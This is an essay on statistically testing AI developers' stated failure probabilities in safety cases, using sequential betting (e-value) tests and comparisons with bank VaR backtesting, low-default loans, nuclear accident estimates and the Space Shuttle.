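Let *p*ₙ be the stated probability for the *n*th case and *y*ₙ its outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The difference *y*ₙ − *p*ₙ measures how surprising the outcome was. If a system with a stated probability of 1% fails, the difference is 0.99, and if it doesn't, the difference is −0.01. Let *S*ₙ be the sum of these differences over the first *n* cases. If each probability is correct given the past, then

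expected *S*ₙ given the past = *S*ₙ₋₁ + (expected *y*ₙ given the past) − *p*ₙ
= *S*ₙ₋₁ + *p*ₙ − *p*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁.

A running total like this is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are another example. The proof doesn't use independence.

The typical size of the total doesn't depend on the correlation either. The next surprise has an average of zero whatever the earlier ones were, so the covariances that inflated the variance in the previous section are zero. If developers had stated the 1,000 probabilities from the first section's calibration table in sequence, the number of failures would typically differ from the expected 30 by about 5, and nobody would have to choose a value for ρ.

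### A bet against the developer

The reviewer can turn this property into a test by betting imaginary money against the developer. Suppose the developer states 1% and the reviewer suspects 5%. The reviewer starts with a stake of 1 and puts all of it on every case. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the payoffs for a stated probability *p* and an alternative *q*. A failure multiplies the stake by *q*/*p*, here 5, and a success multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), here 0.95/0.99 or about 0.96. If the 1% is correct, the expected multiplier is

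0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1,

so the reviewer can't expect to make money. The stake is an example of an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence against a claim whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. The reviewer rejects the developer's probabilities if the stake ever reaches 20.

After three failures and 44 successes, the stake is 5³ × 0.96⁴⁴, or about 20.4 using the unrounded value of 0.96. Three failures within the first 47 cases are therefore enough. One more success before the third failure would leave the stake at 19.5.

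| Failures | Enough to reject if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 cases |
| 3 | 47 cases |
| 4 | 87 cases |
| 5 | 127 cases |

The regulator can check the stake after every case and stop at any time. If the developer is right, every bet is fair, so the expected stake is still 1 even if the regulator stops on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those outcomes alone would push the average above 1. The false alarm rate therefore can't exceed 5%, however long the test goes on. This result is called Ville's inequality.

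An ordinary test doesn't protect against the extra false alarms that come from repeated checking. Suppose a reviewer repeats a 5% binomial test after each of 120 cases and rejects the 1% estimate the first time the result is significant. The false alarm rate rises to about 12%, and it would keep rising with more cases. The betting test has a false alarm rate of 2.2% over the same 120 cases.

Its power is somewhat lower than that of a single test at the end. If the true rate is 5% and the cases are independent, the stake reaches 20 within 120 cases 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the earlier rule of rejecting at four failures. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) says that e-values often lose substantial power when the number of cases has a fixed maximum. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that this loss can be avoided. The reviewer can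 take a test designed for a fixed number of cases and track the chance, given the outcomes so far, that it will end in a rejection. If three of the first 47 systems have failed and the stated 1% is correct, there is a 52% chance of at least one more failure among the other 73, so the reviewer has to continue. A fourth failure would make rejection certain, and the reviewer could stop there. This works well for a known set of 120 cases at 1%, but a regulator usually won't know how many safety cases will arrive or what probabilities developers will state.

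The choice of alternative also affects the power. If the true rate is 5%, a bet on 5% typically takes about 73 cases to reach 20. If the true rate is 2%, the same bet tends to lose money, even though the developer's estimate is half the true rate. A bet on 2% would tend to grow, but would need roughly 765 cases. A reviewer unsure which alternative to choose can split the stake among several, including some below 1%, or use the record so far to choose each new one.

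Henzi and colleagues designed their e-value to replace the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts forecasts into groups and compares expected with observed counts, much as a calibration table does. They applied both tests to forecasts of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For a single set of forecasts, the old test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, depending on how they formed the groups. (A p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the forecasts are accurate.) An analyst could therefore have picked groups that gave the result they wanted. The e-value test doesn't require this choice. In simulations, it flagged accurate forecasts at most 1% of the time, against about 5% for the old test, but it also missed more real errors.

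### Betting only on the cases that matter

The reviewer can bet only on pivotal cases, such as those in which the developer's probability is at most 2% and the reviewer's is higher, because skipping a case leaves the stake unchanged, which is also fair. The regulator cares whether the true probability is above 2%, so the reviewer should bet against 2% instead of the developer's exact number. With an alternative of 7%, a failure multiplies the stake by 3.5 and a success by about 0.95. If the true probability is below 2%, the expected multiplier is below 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

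Both multipliers equal 1 + 2.55 × (*y* − 0.02). The regulator's saving from following the reviewer in such a case is 100 × (*y* − 0.02), so the stake goes up exactly when the reviewer's advice would have saved money. With 40 pivotal cases and a true failure rate of 7%, this test has 32% power, compared with 54% for the binomial test described earlier. With 95 cases, the powers are 68% and 80% respectively.

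The reviewer can also bet on every case with a stated probability of at most 2%, again using 2% as the claim. The low estimates in Set B, where developers stated 0.1% and the true rate was 1%, would pass because the reviewer's stake would tend to shrink. Set A, where developers stated 1% and the true rate was 3%, should fail. But even with the best bet, the stake would typically need about 1,350 cases to reach 20, and Set A has only 500 cases with a stated probability of 1%.

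The reviewer has to select the cases before seeing their outcomes. Suppose the developer's 1% is correct, and the reviewer bets on 5% but quietly drops every system that didn't fail. The stake would then reach 25 once any two of 120 systems had failed, and there is a 34% chance of that happening. Few reviewers would do this openly, but someone might reread a safety case after a failure and decide that it had been pivotal all along. To prevent this, the regulator could require reviewers to file their own dated probabilities.

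A valid test can miss errors that the reviewer has no information about. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) audited sales forecasts for a chain of shops by Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model. Audits that used only the past record rarely rejected the forecasts for the middle of the range. Audits that also took account of promotions and Saturdays found clear errors. Similarly, a reviewer who couldn't identify the 40 riskier systems among the 400 given a 1% estimate would have had nothing to bet on, because 1% was correct for the group as a whole.

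### Weather and inflation forecasts

Nobody has published such a test on AI safety cases, but researchers in other fields have experience with them. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed tests for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. Each forecast is a full probability distribution, and they record the percentile of that distribution at which the actual temperature falls. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes should fall at every percentile equally often. The test estimates from earlier days which percentiles come up too often and bets that the pattern will continue.

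In simulations with 360 forecasts, these tests had about the same power as standard ones when they could stop as soon as the stake reached 20, but less power when only the final stake counted.

Arnold and colleagues then tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations over about five years. For the one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin, the stake was above ten million at the end of 2011 but close to zero at the end of the test. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards, so the errors nearly cancelled and the forecasts looked nearly perfect over the whole period. After the bias changed direction, the reviewer's bets were on the wrong side and the stake collapsed. A falling stake therefore doesn't show that forecasts have improved. At Helgoland, the evidence against the one-day temperature forecasts built up mainly between January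 and June of each year, so the forecasters knew where to look for the fault.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies the method to nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. It compares the results with those of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether outcomes are spread evenly over the percentiles. For American inflation one month ahead, three versions of a popular economic model passed the standard test, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.40. But their forecasts were far too confident, so the stakes against them rose sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and eventually peaked between 10²² and 10³⁰. Another model's one-month forecasts for the euro area also passed, with a p-value of 0.815, but the stake against them began to climb in late 2022 and reached about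 ten million.

Some of this advantage may have little to do with betting in sequence. In earlier simulations by Arnold and colleagues, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting biased forecasts but worse at detecting forecasts that were too narrow or too wide, the main fault here. The comparison also sometimes favoured the standard test. For one machine-learning model's one-month forecasts in the euro area, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.004, while the stake rose to about 100 early on and then spent most of the period below 1.

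### Cases submitted together

The sequential assumption fails if developers state their probabilities before they know the earlier outcomes. This would happen with the 120 systems that relied on one red-team exercise if all the developers submitted on the same day. Each 1% estimate would be correct on its own, but the later estimates would not be correct conditional on the earlier failures, which no one would have seen yet.

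Multiplying the e-values is then invalid. With a bet on a 5% failure rate, the product for all 120 cases reaches 20 if at least five systems fail. The chance of this is 0.7% if the systems are independent, but 8% if they share the exercise. With a shared exercise, the expected value of the product, which should be at most 1, is about 50 million. Nearly all of that comes from the one-in-ten chance that the exercise is flawed.

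Averaging the e-values remains valid however the cases are linked, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that when the dependence is unknown, essentially no other rule that treats all the e-values alike does better. But averaging severely reduces the test's power. With a bet on 5%, the average could never exceed 5, even if all 120 systems failed. The most aggressive bet multiplies the stake by 100 for a failure and by 0 for a success, so the average reaches 20 only if at least 24 systems fail, the same cutoff as the worst-case rule in the previous section.

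The regulator can recover most of the power by taking cases in smaller rounds. Suppose the 120 systems arrive in 12 rounds of ten, and developers know the outcomes of all earlier rounds before stating new probabilities. The reviewer averages the e-values within each round and multiplies the averages together. Each case carries a tenth of the stake, so the reviewer can bet more aggressively, for example on a failure rate of 30%. A round with no failures multiplies the stake by 0.71, and a round with one failure multiplies it by 3.6. If the true rate is 5% and the systems are independent, the power is about 73%, slightly below the 77% for cases taken one at a time. The false alarm rate stays below 5% however the systems within a round depend on each other. The main drawback is that twelve rounds with year-long risk periods take at least twelve years.

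### Overlapping risk periods

Most safety cases will probably arrive at staggered times rather than all at once or in neat rounds. The sample claim about the coding assistant covered all of 2027, with a decision on the outcome by 30 June 2028. If a similar case arrives every month, developers will state 17 more probabilities before the first outcome is settled.

Arnold and colleagues deal with this by splitting the forecasts into separate series. Here there would be 18 series, each with cases 18 months apart, so that every outcome is known before the next case in its series. The reviewer multiplies the e-values within each series and averages the 18 products. Ten years of monthly submissions would give 120 cases, but only six or seven in each series. If five systems fail and each belongs to a different series, the average is about 1.6. Multiplying all 120 e-values would have given 27, but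 that would be valid only if each outcome had been known before the next case.

If the regulator decides to stop early, it has to wait for the outcomes still pending and include them in the average. Otherwise it can use a stricter rule from the same paper, which averages the highest value each series has reached and divides by *e* × ln *h*, where *h* is the number of series and *e* is about 2.718. With 18 series, the average of the highest values has to reach 157 instead of 20.

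The inflation study shows how much this can weaken the evidence against a bad model. One crude model projected a rolling average of past inflation. The standard test rejected its American forecasts at every horizon, but the stake against them peaked at about 10³⁴ for one-month forecasts and at about 10¹³, 10⁶ and 10³ for forecasts three, six and twelve months ahead. Some other models were so overconfident that the stakes against their twelve-month forecasts still grew enormously. Almost any test would detect errors that large, and a regulator would worry more about missing a twofold error in a 1% estimate.

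A regulator could shorten the wait by asking for monthly probabilities instead of yearly ones, although each would be smaller and so harder to check. It could also ask the developer to keep updating its estimate for the full year. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proposes a test for such repeated forecasts of a single event. A good forecaster's successive estimates form a martingale, meaning they have no predictable drift, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. If a developer starts at 1% for every system and usually drifts up to 3% by the summer, the reviewer can conclude, without waiting for a failure, that the initial estimates were too low. The test works only if the developer revises its estimates honestly.

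### Failures discovered late

A failure discovered late causes a similar problem, because developers have already stated new probabilities without knowing about it. Anthropic found three of its four incidents of unauthorized access in one review of old transcripts. If a reviewer had entered them as three successive failures, each with a stated probability of 1%, the stake would have risen 125-fold, even though the company had no chance to revise its estimates between incidents. It would be safer to treat the three as a single round and average them with the other cases open at the time.

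Waiting longer before settling outcomes would catch more of these failures but increase the overlap. If the regulator allowed two years for investigation after each risk period, monthly submissions would have to be split into 36 series, each with only three or four cases after ten years. A shorter wait makes the test more powerful but records some failures as successes, which favors the developer.

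### Learning from early failures

When outcomes arrive in time, a developer has to use them in its next estimate. Suppose again that all the systems rely on one red-team exercise with a 10% chance of being flawed, but that they now come one after another. The first developer correctly states a 1% chance of failure. If that system fails, the chance that the exercise is flawed rises to 55%, and the second developer should state about 3.3%. After a second failure, the third should state about 5.2%. If instead the first 40 systems have no failures, the next estimate should fall to about 0.6%.

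A developer that states 1% every time, regardless of earlier outcomes, is in effect claiming that the outcomes are independent. If the exercise turns out to be flawed and the stake passes 20, I don't think the developer can complain of a false alarm, provided it knew about the earlier failures. The regulator should therefore publish outcomes promptly, including those of other companies' systems.

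However, a sequential check is a weak test of the developer's judgement at the start of the exercise. A more trusting developer might put the chance of a flaw at 1% instead of 10%, and so start with a forecast of 0.55%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by 11, which is also the ratio between the two developers' initial odds. The trusting developer is therefore always one failure behind, reaching 1% after the first failure and 3.3% after the second. A reviewer would have little chance of telling the two developers apart from a single exercise, although the trusting one understated the risk of the first system by almost half.

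## What happened when stated probabilities were compared with outcomes

Large banks come much closer than AI developers to meeting the conditions for a sequential check. A bank forecasts its trading losses every business day and learns the outcome the next, so it collects about 250 outcomes a year. Nuclear operators, NASA and lenders to safe borrowers have had far fewer failures to learn from.

### Banks' trading losses

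A bank's usual forecast is its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the bank states a value at risk of $10 million and loses $12 million the next day, its supervisor counts a breach. A bank with accurate forecasts should have two or three breaches in 250 trading days.

The Basle (now Basel) Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, attached a penalty to this count in its 1996 *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"*. A bank had to hold capital equal to a multiple of its value at risk, and the multiple depended on the number of breaches in the past 250 days. The multiple was 3 for up to four breaches (the green zone), rose in steps from 3.4 to 3.85 for five to nine (yellow), and was 4 for ten or more (red). If breaches are independent, the binomial distribution gives the rule's false alarm rate and power.

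| True breach rate | Chance of 5 or more breaches | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 97.3% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

The committee used both cutoffs because a cutoff of five would reject about one in nine banks with accurate models each year, while a cutoff of ten would miss 78% of the banks whose losses exceed the bound three times as often as they should. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the higher multiple by showing that its model is sound, but in the red zone the increase is almost automatic.

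The penalty is sized to roughly correct the bank's forecast. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the bank's bound covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, a true 99% bound is about 1.14 times as large, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. An AI regulator could do the same without deciding whether a developer had been careless or unlucky. If the developer's systems had failed twice as often as it stated, the regulator could double the developer's next estimate before comparing it with the decision threshold.

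For years the typical error was to overstate risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. If the banks' bounds had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them about 74 times, but they did so only twice. The Basel rule puts such a bank in the green zone because it penalizes only underestimates of risk.

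How the banks counted losses may be part of the explanation. Value at risk covers changes in the value of positions a bank already holds, but Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested it against profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day. If a bank's positions lose $11 million against a bound of $10 million, but it earns $2 million in fees that day, it records a loss of $9 million and no breach. Frésard and Pérignon show with bank data and simulations that this can lead supervisors to accept inaccurate models. The Basle Committee warned about fee income in 1996 but let national supervisors choose which profits to emphasize. Rules that took effect in 2013 required banks to exclude fee income.

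The 2007–2009 financial crisis exposed the opposite error. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily VaR bounds of five large American banks with their trading results before and after the start of June 2007.

| Bank | Breach rate before the crisis | Breach rate during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
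| 4 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0% (shorter record) | 2.7% |

Over the two periods combined, four of the five banks had breach rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. A reviewer who looked only at the totals would have passed those four banks, although their bounds had been too high for years and were then far too low during the crisis. Tests for clustering rejected the hypothesis that breaches were independent at every bank.

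In a student research project, Chen and Zheng (2010) found a similar problem across banks rather than over time. The five largest Canadian banks had 47 breaches in 4,340 trading days around the crisis, close to the 43 expected. But Bank of Montreal had 26 and Royal Bank of Canada had 16, while the other three banks had five combined.

The American banks' bounds went wrong in the crisis mainly because they adjusted too slowly. The banks calculated them from one to five years of past market movements, so calm years kept the bounds low after markets had become turbulent. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a simple statistical model that reacts quickly to recent swings in a bank's profits. Its breach rates in the crisis were between 2.4% and 3.4%, with little sign of clustering. But the banks' own bounds were generally better at predicting which days would bring large gains or losses. As with the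 developer who stated 3.1% for every system, the better-calibrated forecasts were not always the more informative ones.

A bank can also go straight from having no breaches to the red zone. According to the trade magazine Risk's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), UBS announced 16 breaches of its 99% bound in 2007, its first since 1998. A bank with accurate bounds has an 8% chance of a year with no breaches, but only about one chance in 500 million of eight such years in a row. The clean record was therefore strong evidence that the bounds didn't match their stated 1%, but not that they would soon be too low. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the American banks' bounds were too high again after the crisis.

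### When regulators set the count aside

The 1996 rule included an exception for sudden changes in the markets. If ten breaches all had the same cause, the committee thought a supervisor could simply tell the bank to update its model. It wanted supervisors to use this exception only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the most important American banks had 57 breaches in the first quarter of 2020, when markets crashed. That is 6.3 per bank. A bank with accurate estimates would expect 0.6 in a quarter of about 62 trading days. Under the normal rule, the breaches across American banks would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion, but regulators first froze the capital multiples and later excluded every breach between 6 and 27 March.

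Abboud and colleagues argue that the markets were mainly to blame for the breaches. They applied several standard models to a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model had six breaches in the quarter and the worst had eleven. This is good evidence that the banks had not been unusually careless, though banks usually set cautious bounds, which may also have reduced their number of breaches. Regulators also worried that demanding more capital during a crash could make it worse.

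However, a supervisor needs to know both whether the bank's forecast was reasonable and whether the stated 1% was right, and the benchmark helps only with the first question. If all the available models underestimate the risk, the financial system is less safe than forecast, whoever is to blame. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a new attack got past every company's filter in one month. The regulator could reasonably excuse the developers, but it should still keep those failures in the calibration table.

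The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keep the cutoffs at five and ten breaches. They also check each trading desk separately. A desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 breaches of a 99% bound in a year, or more than 30 of a 97.5% bound. Both limits are 4.8 times the expected number. The rules also count a day as a breach if the bank can't produce the profit or the forecast. Counting a disputed break-in as a failure when the developer can't produce its logs follows the same principle.

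### Loans that rarely default

Banks also lend to governments, other banks and very safe companies, which can go years without a default. There are too few defaults to estimate a rate in the ordinary way, and an estimate of zero would be absurd. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose using an upper confidence limit as the estimate.

Their example has 800 borrowers in three grades, with 100 in grade A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C. Nobody defaults during the year. The only other assumption is that the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so a borrower in A is no more likely to default than one in B, and a borrower in B no more likely than one in C.

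The default rates for grades B and C must be at least as high as the rate for A. Higher rates in B and C would make a year without defaults less likely, so the highest plausible rate for A comes from assuming that all three rates are equal. If defaults are independent, the 3/*n* rule for clean records then gives A a 95% upper limit of about 0.37%, based on all 800 borrowers. For B, the bank can use only the 700 borrowers in B and C, since A might be safer, and for C it can use only the 300 in C.

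The table shows the limits at two levels of confidence. The last two columns allow for linked defaults, using the one-factor model with an asset correlation of 0.12, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for companies.

| Grade | Borrowers used | Independent, 50% | Independent, 95% | Linked, 50% | Linked, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.15% | 1.31% |
| B | 700 | 0.10% | 0.43% | 0.17% | 1.45% |
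| C | 300 | 0.23% | 0.99% | 0.37% | 2.78% |

For grade C, the estimate from one record without any defaults ranges from 0.23% to 2.78%, depending on the confidence level chosen. A regulator with a 2% threshold would restrict grade C if it used the highest estimate, but not if it used any of the others. Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate confidence levels but leave the choice open, and suggest that supervisors might set one level for everybody.

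If the same 800 borrowers had no defaults over five years instead of one, the 95% limit for grade A with linked defaults would fall from 1.31% to 0.16%. Five times as many years reduces the limit eightfold because most of the uncertainty comes from conditions that affect all borrowers in the same year. Pluto and Tasche assume here that the correlation between neighboring years is only 0.3. The extra years would help less if good and bad years came in longer runs.

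The low limit for grade A also depends on the ranking assumption. Grade A has only 100 borrowers, and on its own its 95% limit under independence would be about 3% instead of 0.37%. Bankers can base the ranking on long experience of which borrowers are safer. An AI developer might assume that its newest model is no riskier than its older ones because it has better safeguards, and use the older models' clean records to support a low estimate. But the newest model is usually also the most capable, so it could easily be riskier than the older ones.

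According to Tasche, banks use the method widely, though critics find it too conservative and object to the arbitrary confidence level. British regulators encouraged something close to it by requiring firms in this position to base their estimates on the upper end of a confidence interval, while letting each firm choose the interval. Tasche's alternative is a Bayesian estimate that starts with every default rate equally likely. With *k* defaults among *n* independent borrowers, its average is

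(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This rule gives 0.12% for no defaults among 800 borrowers and 0.2% for one among 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini used the same rule to estimate a developer's chance of success on its next product. It replaces the choice of confidence level with the choice of a particular starting opinion.

Neither method is much use for checking probabilities a bank has already stated. Pluto and Tasche say experts' estimates would normally fall well below the upper limits, so comparing the two would add little information. The limits are more useful for making a bank hold enough capital when the record is too short to show whether its experts are right.

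### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of severe accidents since the 1970s, usually as a core damage frequency, which is how often a reactor's fuel is expected to overheat enough to be damaged or melt. A 1975 US government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

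*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The three are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the total is five if Fukushima's three damaged reactors are counted separately. The observed rate is therefore between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000 reactor-years, or four to ten times the predicted rate.

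If the estimate of one event per 20,000 reactor-years were right, we would expect an average of 0.75 events in 15,000 reactor-years. With so few events, the choice of what to count can determine the result of the comparison.

| Events counted | Number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 17% |
| All three accidents | 3 | 4% |
| All five damaged reactors | 5 | 0.1% |

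A reviewer could argue for any of the rows. Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design, so the reviewer could reasonably leave it out. But then the reviewer should also leave out the years that similar Soviet reactors ran safely, which would lower the 17%. The last row exaggerates the evidence against the prediction because it treats the three reactors at Fukushima as independent, although the same tsunami disabled their cooling.

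A reviewer could also add events to the count, such as the partial core meltdowns that the 2012 paper lists among lesser nuclear incidents. Whether these belong depends on what level of damage the prediction referred to and whether it covered small and experimental reactors. The nuclear industry could have settled both questions by defining the predicted event in advance. People now have to settle them knowing how each answer would affect the result.

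In a 2016 paper, the physicist Suvrat Raju used Bayesian analysis to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record. Raju concluded that the record ruled out the predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards had varied over time and between regions. A simplified calculation with invented starting beliefs shows how such a test works and how much the result depends on the prediction. Suppose an observer assigns a 99% probability to a predicted accident rate and 1% to a rate of one in 3,000 reactor-years, and three accidents then occur in 15,000 reactor-years.

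If the prediction is one in 20,000, three accidents are about 4.2 times as likely under the higher rate. The odds in favor of the prediction fall from 99:1 to about 23:1, so the observer is still 96% confident. If the prediction is one in 100,000, the accidents are about 290 times as likely under the higher rate, and confidence falls to 25%. The three accidents are therefore modest evidence against Rasmussen's figure but strong evidence against the much lower figures engineers have calculated for some newer designs. Those designs have also had less time to build a record, and a defender could fairly say that accidents at old reactors don't refute a claim about new ones.

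The predictions may also have a built-in error. Engineers can estimate how often core damage will occur by multiplying the frequency of dangerous faults by the share of the time that the safety systems are unavailable. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this is too optimistic, because the proportion of faults that lead to core damage need not equal that share. For example, suppose a plant has one dangerous fault every 100 years and its emergency pump is unavailable 1% of the time. Multiplying gives one accident in 10,000 years. But if maintenance both disables the pump and causes faults, 5% of the faults might occur while the pump is off, and the true figure would be one in 2,000 years. The coding assistant's safety case contains the same mistake, because it multiplies the failure rates of the filter and the monitoring.

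Because accidents are so rare, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also studied near misses since 1979, through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. For each serious incident or fault, analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. They call the event a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. Suppose 100 reactors have three precursors in a year, one with a probability of one in 1,000 and two with one in 10,000. The probabilities add up to 0.0012 over 100 reactor-years, which suggests a core damage frequency of about one in 83,000 reactor-years.

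This gives the regulator evidence every year instead of once in a decade or more. But the probabilities for the remaining steps come from the same kind of risk model that produced the original prediction. If the model omits a way for a fault to become an accident, the precursor count will omit it too. The program is better at identifying troublesome plants and components than at proving that the overall frequency is right.

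### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's managers gave the lowest. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

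Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The managers' estimate implied a one in 4,000 chance of a loss within 25 flights, while the engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance. This single failure was enough to discredit the managers' estimate.

The 24 safe flights before the loss gave almost no evidence about whether the managers' or the engineers' figure was right. They were only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure, whereas a loss on the next flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers'. Someone who was 99% confident in the managers' figure before the first flight should have been slightly more confident in it after the 24th, and about 11% confident after the 25th.

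The shuttle program ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, the second being Columbia in 2003. If the risk of loss per flight were one in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about one in a million. If the risk were one in 100, the chance would be 39%. Two losses are too few to prove the engineers right, though the story is sometimes told that way. The 95% confidence interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 0.2% to 5%, so a risk of one in 30 would also fit.

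NASA's later analysis suggests that the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. In 2011 its analysts applied a modern risk model to the shuttle's history, including hazards that NASA had since discovered and fixed. They put the risk at around one in ten on the earliest flights and around one in 90 on the last ones. The flight record can't confirm the one-in-ten figure either. If the risk had been one in ten on each of the first 24 flights, the chance that all of them would return safely was 8%, which is low enough to raise some doubt about the estimate but not to reject it.

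Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger accident, and insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights before the Columbia accident. Managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because the shuttles had returned safely. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not a measure of the remaining safety margin. In the nuclear precursor program, a similar near miss would have raised the estimated risk.

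Records of earlier rocket flights also provided a better basis for estimating the shuttle's risk. Feynman cited a range safety officer who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. Feynman suggested a rate of one in 50 for mature rockets and thought special care might bring it below one in 100. An outside reviewer with those records could have challenged the managers' figure of one in 100,000 before the first launch. NASA might have replied that the shuttle was built to higher standards because it carried people, but it would have had to explain why those standards made it a thousand times safer.

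### How AI safety cases compare

The four records differ in more than the number of failures.

| Field | Outcomes | Main links between them | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading losses | About 250 a year for each bank | Market crises hit many days and banks at once | The number of breaches raises required capital |
| Low-default loans | Hundreds of borrowers, few or no defaults | Recessions | The cautious estimate feeds into required capital |
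| Nuclear power | 3 to 5 core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | Shared designs and sites | No accident count fixed in advance |
| Space Shuttle | 2 losses in 135 flights | One design, with changes after each accident | No loss count fixed in advance |

Only the trading rule sets in advance how many failures trigger a penalty. Despite its weak statistics, it survived the 2007–2009 crisis largely unchanged, partly because supervisors already received the data and had the power to change how much capital a bank must hold. AI regulators mostly lack both. Nuclear regulators and NASA changed a great deal after their accidents, but in response to investigations of the causes, not because the number of failures had crossed a limit.

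AI safety cases share the dependence found in all four fields. But AI models change much faster than reactors, which can run for decades on the same basic design, so an AI company's record may cover systems that nobody uses any more. The shuttle is a closer parallel because its risk changed over time, but NASA's changes mostly made the same vehicle safer, while a new AI model may be able to do more harm than the one it replaces.

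How much a regulator could learn from outcomes depends on the type of failure. Probability estimates for a catastrophe are harder to check in AI than in nuclear power, because AI has no comparable record of accidents and no agreed list of precursors. For break-ins, a record of one or two failures among a few hundred systems would resemble that of a low-default loan portfolio, and might support only an upper limit on the probability of a break-in.

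Tests of safeguards could produce data more like a bank's. Each evening, the company behind the coding assistant could set an upper bound on how many of the next day's planted test attacks would get past its filter, expecting the count to exceed the bound on only 1% of days. If the count actually exceeded it on 5% of days, and the days were independent, the Basel cutoff of five breaches would catch the error within a year 99.5% of the time. But the company would probably base its bound on recent attacks, much as the banks based theirs on recent markets, so a year with few breaches would be weak evidence that the bound would hold in the week when somebody publishes a new way past the filter.

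## Developers who know the test, and outcomes nobody sees

Banks know the Basel cutoffs in advance, but their supervisors see a profit or loss for every trading day. AI developers would also know how the regulator planned to check them, but the regulator would never see many of the outcomes. The checks described so far work best if developers state what they believe and somebody records every failure, and the regulator can't safely assume either.

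### Passing a test without any knowledge

The easiest check to beat compares the number of failures with the total that developers predicted. A developer who knows nothing can give the first system a 50% chance of failure, then give each later system 100% if the previous one failed and 0% if it didn't. The sum of these probabilities never differs from the number of failures by more than a half. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) uses essentially this trick to show how weak such a check is.

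The trick would soon show up in a calibration table, because most of the systems given a 100% chance of failure would not fail. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster with no knowledge can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever happens, by choosing the forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022) gives a short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts* and reports that several journals rejected the original paper because the result "cannot be true".

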